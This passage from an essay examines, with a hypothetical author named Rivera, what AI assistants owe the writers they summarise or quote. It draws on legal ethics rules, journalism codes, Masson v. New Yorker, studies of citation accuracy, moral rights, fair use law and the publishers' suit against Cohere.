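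*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports experiments in which a bystander shares an environment with an assistant and its user. Helping the user could leave the bystander with less influence over what happened next. How often this happened depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even when the environment's layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always make it more common. An author is an unusual bystander because a summary affects her reputation and readership rather than her freedom to move around. Still, the result suggests that developers can sometimes protect outsiders by choosing a better objective, without making the assistant less capable.

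Few designers have put such ideas into practice. Chen and colleagues identified 118 instances of risk from assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. Researchers had implemented or tested a response to only 32 of them. One of these responses made the assistant more loyal to its principal when another person pressured it.

### The author's claims as limits on means

In a middle position, the *constraint view*, the user sets the assistant's goals, and other people's claims only rule out certain ways of reaching them. Gabriel and Keeling note that several commentators rely on something like John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may use AI as they wish as long as they do not harm others. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who favours "broad bounds set by society" and user choice within them. Their own appeal to rights also tends to support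 the constraint view, so the stakeholder and constraint views may be closer in practice than in theory.

Suppose a user asks for two sentences on Rivera's essay. On the stakeholder view, the assistant has some reason to recommend the whole essay, because Rivera would gain a reader. On the constraint view, it has no such reason and only needs to keep the two sentences accurate, which it owes to both Rivera and the user. The agent view also requires accuracy, but only for the user's sake.

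### What lawyers owe to the other side

Lawyers are a useful test because they owe their clients strong loyalty and their profession has written down what they owe everyone else. The American Bar Association publishes model rules, which many states have adopted with changes. Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* bars a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The lawyer must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless confidentiality forbids it. Beyond that, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts to an opponent. However, according to the comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, "partially true but misleading statements" can amount to false ones.

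The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4* forbids tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. It also imposes a small positive duty to strangers by requiring a lawyer who receives a document sent by mistake to promptly tell the sender. According to the comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons*, lawyers must put the client's interests above other people's but may not disregard other people's rights. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* adds that aggressive advocacy is permissible if it is lawful. These rules are very close to the constraint view, and they show that a profession can combine strong loyalty to clients with duties to outsiders.

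The comparison fails in an important respect, however, because Rule 4.1 protects third persons to whom a lawyer speaks, and an assistant usually speaks to its own client. When it summarises Rivera's essay for a user, it resembles a lawyer telling a client what the other side's letter says. A lawyer who garbled the letter would let the client down, but would not be making a false statement to a third person. If the user then writes to the council, the councillors are the third persons, and Rule 4.1 supports a duty to them. Rule 4.4 is more helpful to Rivera because it covers people the lawyer never addresses, but it protects her only from gratuitous mistreatment and violations of her legal rights.

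Rule 4.1 also concerns statements that the lawyer *knows* to be false, while an assistant that misquotes someone has often just made a mistake. A standard of care would fit such mistakes better. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes one that requires agents to show the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, but they owe this care to the principal. An opponent in court usually has a lawyer and a judge to correct the record, whereas Rivera may never learn that the conversation took place. This is a reason to ask more of an assistant than of an advocate.

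Unlike many advocates, an assistant can sometimes check the user's account of the other person. If the user has attached Rivera's essay, the assistant can read what she wrote, so it has less excuse for repeating the user's mistaken account of it. By contrast, *TrustMI* (2026), which is about how assistants trust their users, describes requests that affect a specific other person when the assistant has only the user's side of the story, such as a complaint about a neighbour.

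Agency law suggests another reason to consider outsiders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that nobody could rely on agents if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest. Similarly, authors who expect assistants to misreport their work may keep the best of it off the open web, which would hurt users. *AI Agents and the Law* holds that pure chat generally involves no third party. That is true if a third party is someone who makes a deal with the agent, but an answer can harm an author who hasn't dealt with anyone.

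### Six hard cases

The positions often recommend the same reply for different reasons. Six kinds of request help to separate them.

| Request or situation | Agent view | Stakeholder view | Constraint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sided brief | Write it without deceiving its readers | Write it, considering the effect on Rivera's standing | Write it, but do not claim her support for a conclusion she declined to draw |
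| Hostile criticism | Be as harsh as the user wants, within the law | Balance her reputation against readers' interest in blunt criticism | Be harsh about what she actually said |
| Parody | Write it if readers will recognise it | Also consider whether it is needlessly cruel | Write it if readers will recognise it |
| A summary sought to avoid paying | Provide it if the law allows | Consider a shorter answer and a link | Provide it unless she has a right against substitution |
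| An author who asks not to be summarised | Summarise her anyway | Consider why she objects | Respect any right to control access, but allow discussion of public work |
| A mistake in her essay | Tell the user about it | Balance her embarrassment against readers' need to know | Do not attribute the corrected version to her |

How much a one-sided brief may leave out depends largely on what its readers expect. The councillors know that a campaigner's letter will leave out inconvenient evidence, so the user may omit Rivera's essay entirely. But they don't expect a letter to cite her and hide most of her results. The lawyers' rules similarly distinguish silence from half-truths. People easily miss this distinction. In an ethics column for the D.C. Bar, Hope Todd describes data in which many respondents failed to recognise an omission as a misrepresentation.

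Hostile criticism should raise few problems for an assistant. It can say that five towns are too few and that Rivera's prose is dreadful. Under Rule 4.4, it should probably leave out her divorce, since mentioning that could only humiliate her. On the stakeholder view, her hurt feelings might also count against a harsh review, but a softened one could mislead the people deciding whether to trust her essay, who are stakeholders too.

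The joke in a parody should be obvious from the text itself, because labels marking it as parody tend to disappear when people share screenshots. A parody in which Rivera discovers that rents fall whenever she visits a town will deceive nobody, but a deadpan news report with an invented quotation might deceive some readers.

The positions differ most over summaries requested to avoid paying for the original. Suppose a magazine charges for Rivera's essay, and a user who has been sent a copy wants a summary for a friend who would rather not buy it. An accurate summary does not break a rule against misrepresentation, so someone who holds the constraint view must either argue that authors have a right not to have their work replaced by a summary or accept the lost sale. On the stakeholder view, the lost sale counts only if the friend would otherwise have paid. One summary may therefore cost Rivera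 nothing, but thousands could leave the magazine unable to commission her next essay. Bypassing the paywall to get the essay would raise a separate question about access.

Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* proposes to make web content "payable" by AI agents, so that agents and site owners can cooperate. Cloudflare sells services to site owners, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but a small automatic fee could suit both users and authors. The W3C group behind the draft on user agents favours loyalty to users but also seems concerned about who will produce web pages. It has discussed how to balance automated access with the sustainability of the web, according to a meeting report that API Evangelist reposted.

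An author who asks not to be summarised may really want AI systems to stay off her website. Site owners often make that request in a file called robots.txt, which a program can ignore. Perplexity has argued, according to Fast Company Middle East, that an agent acting on a user's request should be able to reach anything the user could. This is persuasive when one reader uses an agent as a browser, but less so when a company's agents replace millions of human visits, some of which would have brought the site subscriptions or advertising income.

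Asking that nobody summarise a published essay is a much larger demand, because anyone who has read it may tell a friend what it says. Rivera's request has more force if she wrote the text for a small support group. The stakeholder view handles this case well because it makes her reasons relevant, but a constraint based on privacy could protect her too.

Silently correcting an author's mistake can help the author at the user's expense. Suppose Rivera writes that two of her five towns make up 45% of the sample, when the correct figure is 40%. A summary that attributes the 40% figure to her makes her look more careful than she was and deprives the user of a reason to check her other numbers. The assistant should report both her figure and the correct one. If the user only needs the percentage, the assistant can give 40% without attributing it to her. Silently correcting a misspelled town name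 is harmless because it doesn't change her claims.

### Would authors get a veto over criticism?

Duties to authors might give them a way to suppress criticism. A company could complain that every unwelcome summary of its safety report "misrepresents" it, and a cautious developer might respond by making the assistant bland about everyone's work. This would mostly benefit powerful authors, who need the least help.

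The usual reply is that an assistant can report what someone said accurately without deferring to it. It can state Rivera's conclusion exactly and then explain why it is wrong. The report's accuracy depends on her text rather than her approval, since she might prefer a false but flattering summary to a true but damaging one.

This reply works better for the constraint view than for the stakeholder view. Gabriel and Keeling explain that harm, in Mill's principle, includes setbacks to important interests *in which a person has rights*. Rivera plausibly has a right not to have claims falsely attributed to her, but she has no right to a good review. If all her interests count, a bad review sets them back, and defenders of the stakeholder view have to explain why that should not count against publishing it. They can answer that readers' interest in criticism usually outweighs hers. That is probably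 true, but it makes the freedom to criticise depend on a calculation that a nervous developer could get wrong.

Accuracy is also hard to distinguish from deference when people disagree about what a text means. Rivera may insist that her warning governs the whole essay, while a critic argues that her title encourages the generalisation she warns against. An assistant can report both readings. Developers can also require anyone who complains to identify the passage and say what the assistant got wrong about it, rather than just object to the criticism. Even so, a company with a legal department will press its reading harder than a lone essayist can.

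### Who carries the duty

A language model cannot take blame, so duties to authors have to fall on people and companies. How to divide those duties is unsettled, as a recent American case shows. Amazon had obtained a court order restricting Perplexity's shopping assistant on its website. In August 2026, an appeals court lifted the order after finding that Amazon was unlikely to win under a federal anti-hacking law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under that law, which meant that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

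The ruling does not establish that users are responsible for everything their assistants write. The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including torts (civil wrongs such as defamation). In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider could become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to facilitate its users' actions. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, so the ruling may change.

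Control is a better guide to moral responsibility. The developer chooses how to train the model, which passages the retrieval system sends it, and whether the product checks quotations before displaying them. Users can change little of this, and often cannot see it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers plausibly owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The paper is about users, but a developer has just as much control over how its assistant treats authors. The developer should therefore carry most of the responsibility for distortions that nobody requested.

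Users have a different kind of control, because they decide what to do with the answer. *TrustMI* includes cases in which a user will send or publish a text immediately and unchanged, so the assistant cannot see how it is used. If an assistant summarises Rivera faithfully and the user deletes the three flat towns before writing to the council, the user alone is to blame. If the user explains the plan and has the assistant delete them, the developer shares the blame, because it could have trained the assistant to offer an honest brief instead. If the assistant invents a quotation and the user sends it in good faith, the fault is mostly the developer's, though the user should have checked the quotation against the essay first.

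## What journalists and scholars already require of themselves

Journalists hold a writer fully responsible for work done with a tool. In August 2026 the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association with several thousand members, published a draft revision of its code of ethics. ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026) quotes one new line: "Journalists are ethically responsible for their work, regardless of tools and technologies used." CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that the drafters had AI in mind but left the term out so that the code would not become dated. In October, 93% of voting members approved the revised code, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

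Codes like this are useful evidence because the people who wrote them represent others for a living, against deadlines. A rule they have kept for decades is probably one that a busy person can follow. That doesn't show that people do follow it, since SPJ's code is voluntary and a vote shows agreement rather than compliance. The people journalists quote also had no vote on the rules. Scholars' rules have to suit both sides, because the people who cite are also the people who get cited.

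### Context, credit and correction

In the previous revision of its code, SPJ (2014) tells journalists to provide context and take "special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify" when they promote, preview or summarise a story. Summarising is also the most common job of an AI assistant. The code has no separate rule about quotation marks, but a misquotation breaks the general duty of accuracy, and "neither speed nor format" excuses the breach. A deliberate misquotation also breaks the ban on distorting facts or context.

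The same code's rule on credit is "Never plagiarize. Always attribute." *Section 3* of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, which covers accuracy, tells programme-makers to attribute material they did not gather themselves. An older BBC page on trust in online news adds that they should normally attribute claims they cannot corroborate. This kind of attribution is partly a warning to the audience that the BBC is not vouching for the claim.

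RTDNA's *Code of Ethics*, written for American broadcast and digital journalists, gives two reasons for attribution. It helps the audience evaluate what they hear, and it "acknowledges those who contribute to coverage". The second reason concerns the contributor and would apply even if no listener cared about the source. So at least one profession has rejected the sceptic's idea that honesty towards the reader covers everything. SPJ's members still call serving the public their "highest and primary obligation", but they also promise to treat sources and subjects as people who deserve respect. That combination is close to the constraint view of an assistant's duties.

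Journalists also agree that they should correct mistakes openly. SPJ wants corrections to be prompt, prominent and clearly explained. BBC News corrects serious errors by "saying what was wrong as well as putting it right", according to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, a summary of the broadcaster's policies. Readers of the first version need to know that what they remember is false, and they can't learn that from a silent edit.

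Scholars are stricter than journalists about second-hand reports. The BBC's guidelines let its staff rely on a report from a reputable news agency. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, advise authors to read every paper they cite rather than rely on the abstract, and to cite the original study rather than a review that mentions it. They also recommend placing each reference beside the claim it supports, because a reference at the end of a paragraph doesn't show which sentence it covers. Many researchers in their field count a second-hand citation as an error even if the claim is true, partly because it credits the review's author instead of the people who produced the data.

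Suppose an assistant's search turns up a newspaper column that discusses Rivera's essay on the five towns. The assistant could follow the journalists' rule and report Rivera's findings "according to the column", but under the scholars' rule it should open the essay, which takes a few seconds unless the magazine charges for access. If it cannot get the essay, it should name the column so that the user knows she is getting a columnist's account of Rivera's work. An assistant that receives only a few passages of a work is much like a scholar who has read only the abstract, and it should be equally careful about claiming to describe the whole.

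### How far a quotation may depart from the words

None of these rules settles how much a writer may change inside quotation marks. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) deals with that question in detail. Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who had worked for the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him. Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and in 1983 published a long article about him in *The New Yorker*. The article, which later became a book, made him look vain and foolish, mostly through quotations attributed to him. Masson sued for libel over six passages in which the printed words did not match the tapes.

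Malcolm answered that some of their conversations had gone unrecorded and that she had taken notes. Masson denied it. Because the case reached the Court before any trial, the judges had to assume he was right about this and ask whether a jury could find in his favour. They compared each passage with the closest statement on the tapes.

| What Malcolm printed | What the tapes contained | Could a jury find that the meaning had changed? |
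|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues treated him like "an intellectual gigolo" | They saw him as "a private asset but a public liability" | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He called its library "priceless", and elsewhere talked of holding great parties there | Yes, though this was a closer question |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was an old family name | No |
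| He did not know why he had ended a lecture with an insult to psychoanalysis | He ended it that way because he believed the remark was true | Yes |
| Other analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He said that analysis "stands or falls with me now" and that no other analyst shared his position | Yes |
| He refused to keep silent when told it was "the honorable thing to do" | He refused an appeal that also promised he would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

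Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quotation, except to correct grammar or syntax, has knowingly published a falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule. It held that a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it brings about "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Meaning here includes what a remark reveals about the speaker, so boasting that he was the greatest analyst after Freud would damage Masson whether or not it was true.

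The judges had practical reasons for not requiring verbatim quotation. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said. Even those who work from a tape have to choose the punctuation, tidy up rambling sentences and perhaps fix an obvious slip, such as one name used in place of another. The judges saw no workable way to separate tidying from other changes except by looking at the meaning. They also pointed out that an exact quotation can mislead when taken out of context, so a rule of verbatim accuracy would have let some distortions through. Their decision matched newsroom habits. Most journalists change quotes "a great deal of the time", according to a New York Law Journal column on the case.

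The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter than the lower court on another point. The lower court had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court accepted that defence for writers who describe an ambiguous source in their own words. In an earlier case, *Time* magazine had summarised a government report on police brutality without saying that the events described were allegations from a lawsuit. The magazine won, partly because the report itself was unclear about how far its authors believed the allegations. But the Court would not let writers put an interpretation inside quotation marks, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's own statement.

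Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the majority's rule was still too lenient. The Court had to assume that Malcolm had written that Masson said things she knew he had not said. Under the rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Writers have no excuse for misquoting someone they have on tape, and when they are unsure of the words, they can report them without quotation marks.

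Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found that some of the statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel.

For an AI assistant, White has the better argument. Most of the majority's reasons for leniency come from the difficulty of turning speech into print, and Rivera's essay is already in print. An assistant that has retrieved it can copy her sentences exactly, and a simple program can check the quotation against the essay before the user sees it. An assistant relying on parametric memory is more like a reporter who has lost her notes, and White's advice to describe the view without quotation marks suits it well. This standard is stricter than the one libel law applied to Malcolm, but an assistant can easily meet it. The majority's test of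 meaning is still necessary for what exact copying cannot settle, including paraphrases, summaries and cuts.

### The test applied to Rivera

The U.S. Supreme Court's test also considers readers, treating a statement as false if it would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" than the truth would. That works as an editorial standard for the four replies about Rivera, whether or not she could win a lawsuit over any of them.

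The faithful reply passes easily. It is far shorter than the essay and uses different words, but the passage about Masson's middle name also shortened and reworded its source, dropping a long family history and keeping the gist.

The invented quotation, "the rule has finally given tenants some relief", fails because it turns a mixed result into good news for tenants in general, and the word "finally" gives Rivera an attitude she never expressed. The judges would disagree about a milder change, such as putting "rents fell in two of the five" inside quotation marks when Rivera wrote "two of the five saw rents fall". The majority would excuse it, but White would not. A developer should side with White, since the user may copy the line into a letter to the council as Rivera's exact words.

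The overgeneralised reply, "Rivera's essay shows that the rule brings rents down", is a paraphrase, so it gets the extra room that the judges allow for interpretation. It still fails, because that room is for ambiguous sources and Rivera clearly warns against generalising. The reply could also hurt her professionally, since anyone who knows the figures will think she drew a general conclusion from two towns.

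The passage about "the honorable thing" is the best comparison for the selective reply. Malcolm printed most of that exchange nearly as Masson had told it, but she left out the other things he was offered for his silence. Without them, he seemed to be saying that he was the wrong man to ask for honourable conduct. The reply about the two successful towns is also made up of true statements, and its omissions change what a reader will believe about the essay. Checking each sentence against the essay would not be enough to catch this kind of distortion, because the same two sentences would be acceptable as an answer to a narrower question.

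### How often people get it wrong

Careful writers misreport their sources more often than most readers would guess. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked whether the references in medical publications, mostly journal articles, supported the claims attached to them. The studies covered 32,074 of these claims, which the field calls "quotations" although they are usually paraphrases. About 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way, and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

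In one minor error from the review, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, an author stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. By the same standard, the overgeneralised version of Rivera would probably be a serious error, because the essay does not support the claim and warns against it.

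Baethge and Jergas found no sign that quotation accuracy has improved since the 1980s, despite decades of articles urging authors to check their references. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the error rate at 25.4%, with 11.9% seriously wrong. The rate in their new review is lower mostly because they calculated it differently. Many studies report how many references they checked, but a paper often cites the same reference more than once, so the number of claims is larger. For the new review, they estimated the number of claims and divided by that. When they did the same for the 28 older studies, the old rate fell to 17.0%.

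The figure of one in six is only a rough guide, because results varied so much that a new study could plausibly report anything from 5% to 46%. All the studies concern medicine, and they leave out failing to cite someone at all and choosing sources selectively, two faults that matter to authors. Baethge and Jergas think their estimate is more likely too low than too high.

A developer whose assistant misreported one source in six could easily misuse this baseline by claiming that the assistant did as well as doctors writing in journals. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the user would have done without the assistant. If she would have relied on someone else's account of the essay, such as a review article or a newspaper column, then human error is the right comparison, and an assistant that makes fewer mistakes is an improvement for her and for Rivera. If she would have read the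 essay herself, the assistant has added a source of error beyond her own possible misreading. The baseline also does not establish what authors are owed. Medical writers who misreport a study have broken their own rules, and that is not acceptable just because many of them do it.

The tasks also differ. The medical authors cited sources to support their own arguments, which tempts a writer to stretch a finding. A request for a plain summary creates less of that temptation, but it returns when a user wants support for a letter to the council. An assistant that learns about a study from papers that misreport it may also repeat the mistake. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI could spread existing errors this way, though they also think it might help editors detect them.

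### What a published page makes possible

Journalists and assistants both shorten other people's work for readers who may never see the original, and both choose what to leave out. The rules that apply before publication therefore carry over fairly easily: read the source, keep the context, quote exactly, and name the author. The rules that apply afterwards are harder to transfer because they assume a published text with somebody's name on it.

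Vincent, who directs the journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argues in *Perplexity AI vs Journalism* (July 2024) that the form of a published news story serves an ethical purpose. The story appears with a headline, the reporter's name and, increasingly, an account of its sources and methods. Readers can see who made the claims and question how that person checked them, and the reporter can defend the story in public. An AI digest passes on the findings but replaces the reporter's name with a small citation number or a logo.

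His most telling example is Perplexity's daily news podcast, which ran about five minutes and credited its sources only in the written notes. Someone who only listened would not know who had reported the stories. The hosts of Apple's news podcast usually named each outlet aloud. Both programmes were short summaries of other people's reporting, so brevity does not excuse leaving out the credit.

Vincent warns that the form could lose its force if digests become the usual way to get the news, though he does not claim that they have already destroyed it. A link to the original page helps the readers who follow it, but it does little for those who come away thinking that the assistant found the facts, and they are the people he is worried about. He wants AI companies and publishers to work together on fuller credits that distinguish the outlet that broke a story from those that rewrote it minutes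 later. He considers sharing revenue important but insufficient, because readers still would not see who did the reporting.

Named authors can still make errors. Malcolm had a byline, a fact-checking department and the tapes, and the medical papers had named authors too. But other people could find their errors. A fact-checker called Masson before publication, and afterwards he wrote to a newspaper and could compare the printed passages with the recordings. The researchers whose studies Baethge and Jergas combined could check thousands of references because anyone can open a paper and the source it cites.

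Rivera has none of this when an assistant misreports her in a private conversation. She might ask the assistant about her own essay, but other users may get different answers, so an accurate reply is weak evidence of what they hear. Even if she learns of an error and the developer fixes it, there is no corrections column to reach the people who already received the wrong account.

The number of answers an assistant gives makes this worse. When a newspaper misquotes someone, many people read the same error, and one correction can answer it. If 100,000 people ask an assistant about Rivera's essay, and it makes serious errors at the medical authors' rate of 8%, then 8,000 of them will come away with a wrong idea of what she found, and the errors may vary from answer to answer. During the revision of the SPJ code, the society's president, Chris Vaccaro, told CJR that it could apply to "everybody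 creating content", and gave the example of someone writing for a larger audience. An assistant writes each answer for one person, but its answers together may reach more people than any newspaper.

Developers can replace some of what the published page provides. They can put a link to the exact passage beside each claim, so that users can do the checking an editor or critic would otherwise do. They can also give authors an address for reporting errors and, when they confirm an error, tell the users who received it, provided they still have the conversations and can search them without invading anyone's privacy. SPJ also says that journalists should seek out the people they criticise and let them respond. An assistant cannot contact Rivera every time somebody asks what is wrong with her essay, but it can look for and include any reply she has published to her critics.

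## What the law protects: names, meaning and markets

Newspapers and developers can choose to correct a false account of someone's work, but only a court can force them to. The law is therefore good evidence of which duties to authors a society takes seriously enough to enforce. It is weaker evidence of what authors deserve, because legislators bargain with industries and the rules vary by country. Most of the rules were also written before AI assistants existed, and judges are still deciding how to apply them.

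### Moral rights

An author often transfers her economic rights, such as the right to sell copies, to a publisher. Her *moral rights* protect her personal connection with the work. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with more than 180 member countries, she keeps these even after she has transferred her economic rights. They allow her to claim authorship and to object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of her work, or other derogatory action in relation to it, that would harm her honour or reputation.

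The condition about honour or reputation rules out many complaints. In 1982 the sculptor Michael Snow sued a Toronto shopping centre that had tied red ribbons round the necks of his 60 sculpted geese for Christmas. Snow thought the ribbons made the work ridiculous, and other artists agreed. The judge ordered the centre to remove them, giving weight to Snow's opinion because he had reached it reasonably. British judges have wanted more proof. In *Confetti Records v. Warner Music* (2003), a composer complained that rappers had added words about violence and drugs to his track. He lost, partly because he offered no evidence that this had damaged his honour or reputation. French law protects a work's integrity without any such condition.

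The overgeneralised reply could perhaps meet the condition, because it could damage Rivera's professional standing. But she would also have to show that the assistant had changed her work, and a false sentence about an essay does not change the essay. British law covers only a "treatment" of the work, meaning an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation. An abridgement that cut the three flat towns and still carried her name could qualify, but a misleading description probably would not, unless a court somewhere read the treaty's phrase "other derogatory action" broadly.

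British law also makes an exception for work written to report current events, whose writers have no right to be named or to object to distortion. Other writers must formally assert the right to be named before they can enforce it.

Article 10 of the Berne Convention has a more practical rule on credit. It allows people to quote published works within the limits of fair practice, but they must mention the source, and the author too if her name appears on it. This rule fits an assistant that copies a sentence from Rivera's essay, but it doesn't entitle her to credit when the assistant explains her idea in other words, which is the case philosophers found hardest to settle.

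### Words the author never wrote

Britain has a separate right against false attribution, now in section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Anyone, whether or not she is an author, can object when a literary work she did not write is put out under her name. She need not prove harm to her reputation. The right lasts until 20 years after her death.

The courts have applied the right against false attribution to journalism. In 1972 the Court of Appeal upheld damages for the singer Dorothy Squires after the *News of the World* published a journalist's first-person article under her name. In 1998 the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a case against the *Evening Standard* over a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". Each column named its real author and explained that he had imagined the entries. The judge held that Clark's name in the heading and his photograph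 would still mislead a substantial number of readers.

*Clark* is a warning to any developer that lets an assistant write in a living person's voice and relies on a small disclaimer. An invented quotation is less certain to break the rule, because the right covers a literary *work* and a judge might decide that a single sentence is too short to count as one. The rule also applies only to someone who issues copies of the work to the public or communicates it to the public. A developer could argue that an answer to one user is private, but that argument would be weaker if the same invented passage appeared in thousands of answers.

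### The narrow American position

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without enacting general moral rights, because Congress thought existing American law was enough. A year later Congress passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which gives rights of attribution and integrity to the makers of paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs. The work must exist in a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. The act excludes books, newspapers, magazines and electronic publications, so it does not protect Rivera.

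American writers have therefore tried other laws. In *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976), the comedy group Monty Python sued the television network ABC for cutting 24 minutes from a 90-minute broadcast of the group's programmes, partly to make room for commercials. A federal appeals court thought the group would probably win. The writers had kept control over changes to their scripts, so the cuts could infringe copyright. The court also accepted that presenting a mutilated version as Monty Python's work could violate the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, by misrepresenting who made it.

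*Gilliam* seemed to offer authors a substitute for moral rights, but *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) made it much less useful. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar copied the tapes, edited them and sold the result as its own production, without crediting the makers of the original. Fox sued under the Lanham Act, which forbids false claims about the origin of goods. The Supreme Court held that "origin" refers to the producer of the physical goods on sale, not the author of the ideas or words in them. Dastar had made the videotapes it sold, so it had not misstated their origin.

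After *Dastar*, an assistant that explains Smith's 1975 idea without naming her is very unlikely to break American trademark law. A different federal provision forbids people to remove "copyright management information", such as an author's name, but only if they know or should know that this will assist or hide infringement. The news publishers suing OpenAI rely on this provision and argue that the company built its extraction tools to strip out such information, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Even if they are right, the provision protects credit only as a way of protecting copyright.

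Libel law remains available for a false quotation that damages someone's reputation, though *Masson* showed how much an author may have to prove.

### Free facts and protected expression

Copyright protects an author's expression but not her ideas or the facts she reports. Fichte's theory of books made much the same distinction. The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), where a publisher had copied listings from a telephone directory. The Court held that the work of compiling the listings was not enough, alone, to earn copyright. If the first newspaper to report a fire owned the fact of the fire, every other newspaper would need its permission to warn people.

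Anyone may therefore report that rents fell in two of Rivera's five towns. But expression includes more than exact wording. Otherwise, anyone could translate a novel without permission. It also includes the structure, selection and detail an author creates, and a long summary can copy much of this without repeating a sentence.

*Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993) shows how a detailed summary can infringe copyright. The defendant published a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* with detailed accounts of eight episodes. A federal appeals court in New York found that the guide recounted the plot twists and character development in the order of the scripts, so it was in effect an abridgement and infringed. The court accepted that a commentator may need to describe a plot, but this guide gave far more detail than any comment required.

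A summary of news can infringe too, although copyright doesn't protect facts. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles, and in 1999 the same court found that most of the abstracts at issue infringed because they followed the originals so closely. Rivera's essay is somewhere between a business report and a novel. Her rent figures are facts, but her portraits of the towns and the order in which she develops them are expression. A two-sentence summary of her findings takes none of that expression. A summary that follows her from town to town and reuses her comparisons and best lines might take enough to infringe.

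### The fair use factors

A summary that copies protected expression can still be lawful in the United States if it is *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors:

- The purpose of the use, including whether it is *transformative*, which roughly means that it serves a different purpose from the original.
- The nature of the original work. Judges allow more copying from factual works than from fiction.
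- How much the copier took, and how important it was.
- The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Quoting even a few hundred words can infringe copyright. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from former President Ford's unpublished memoirs. The quotations came from the part readers most wanted, about his pardon of Richard Nixon, and their publication led *Time* magazine to cancel its agreement to pay for extracts.

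The market factor in fair use is the closest American law comes to a duty to limit how far a copy replaces the work it copies. It covers the loss when readers take the copied expression in place of the original. A savage review can also ruin a book's sales, but copyright gives the author no claim for that, because the review persuades people not to want the book.

Courts have mostly not decided how the fair use factors apply to AI summaries. In February 2026, the law professor Robert Diab wrote in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* that no court had yet decided whether a summary that closely resembles a protected text might still be fair use. The US Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when it is used to summarise or abridge works such as news articles than when it is used to provide links.

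### Cohere and the "substitutive summary"

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) lists 14 publishers suing Cohere in New York, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian. They allege that Cohere copied articles to train its Command models, fetched more articles while answering users, and supplied "substitutive summaries" that removed any need to visit the publishers' websites.

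Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that Command took facts from the articles and put them into new sentences. She refused on 13 November 2025. She agreed that nobody owns the facts and said she would compare only the original elements in how the publishers had presented them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). But the publishers had attached 75 examples. Fifty contained alleged verbatim copying, and the other 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. Diab reports that one answer reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with tiny changes.

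The phrase "substitutive summaries" makes the ruling sound broader than it was. An answer that includes eight of an article's ten paragraphs is hardly a summary, and McMahon did not have to decide whether a real summary would infringe. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) calls Cohere's argument almost frivolous given the examples, but suggests that the company may have been thinking of other kinds of answers. It also questions how much the examples will prove later. The publishers' investigators obtained them, and Cohere says no genuine customer would have used the product that way. At this early stage, McMahon only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

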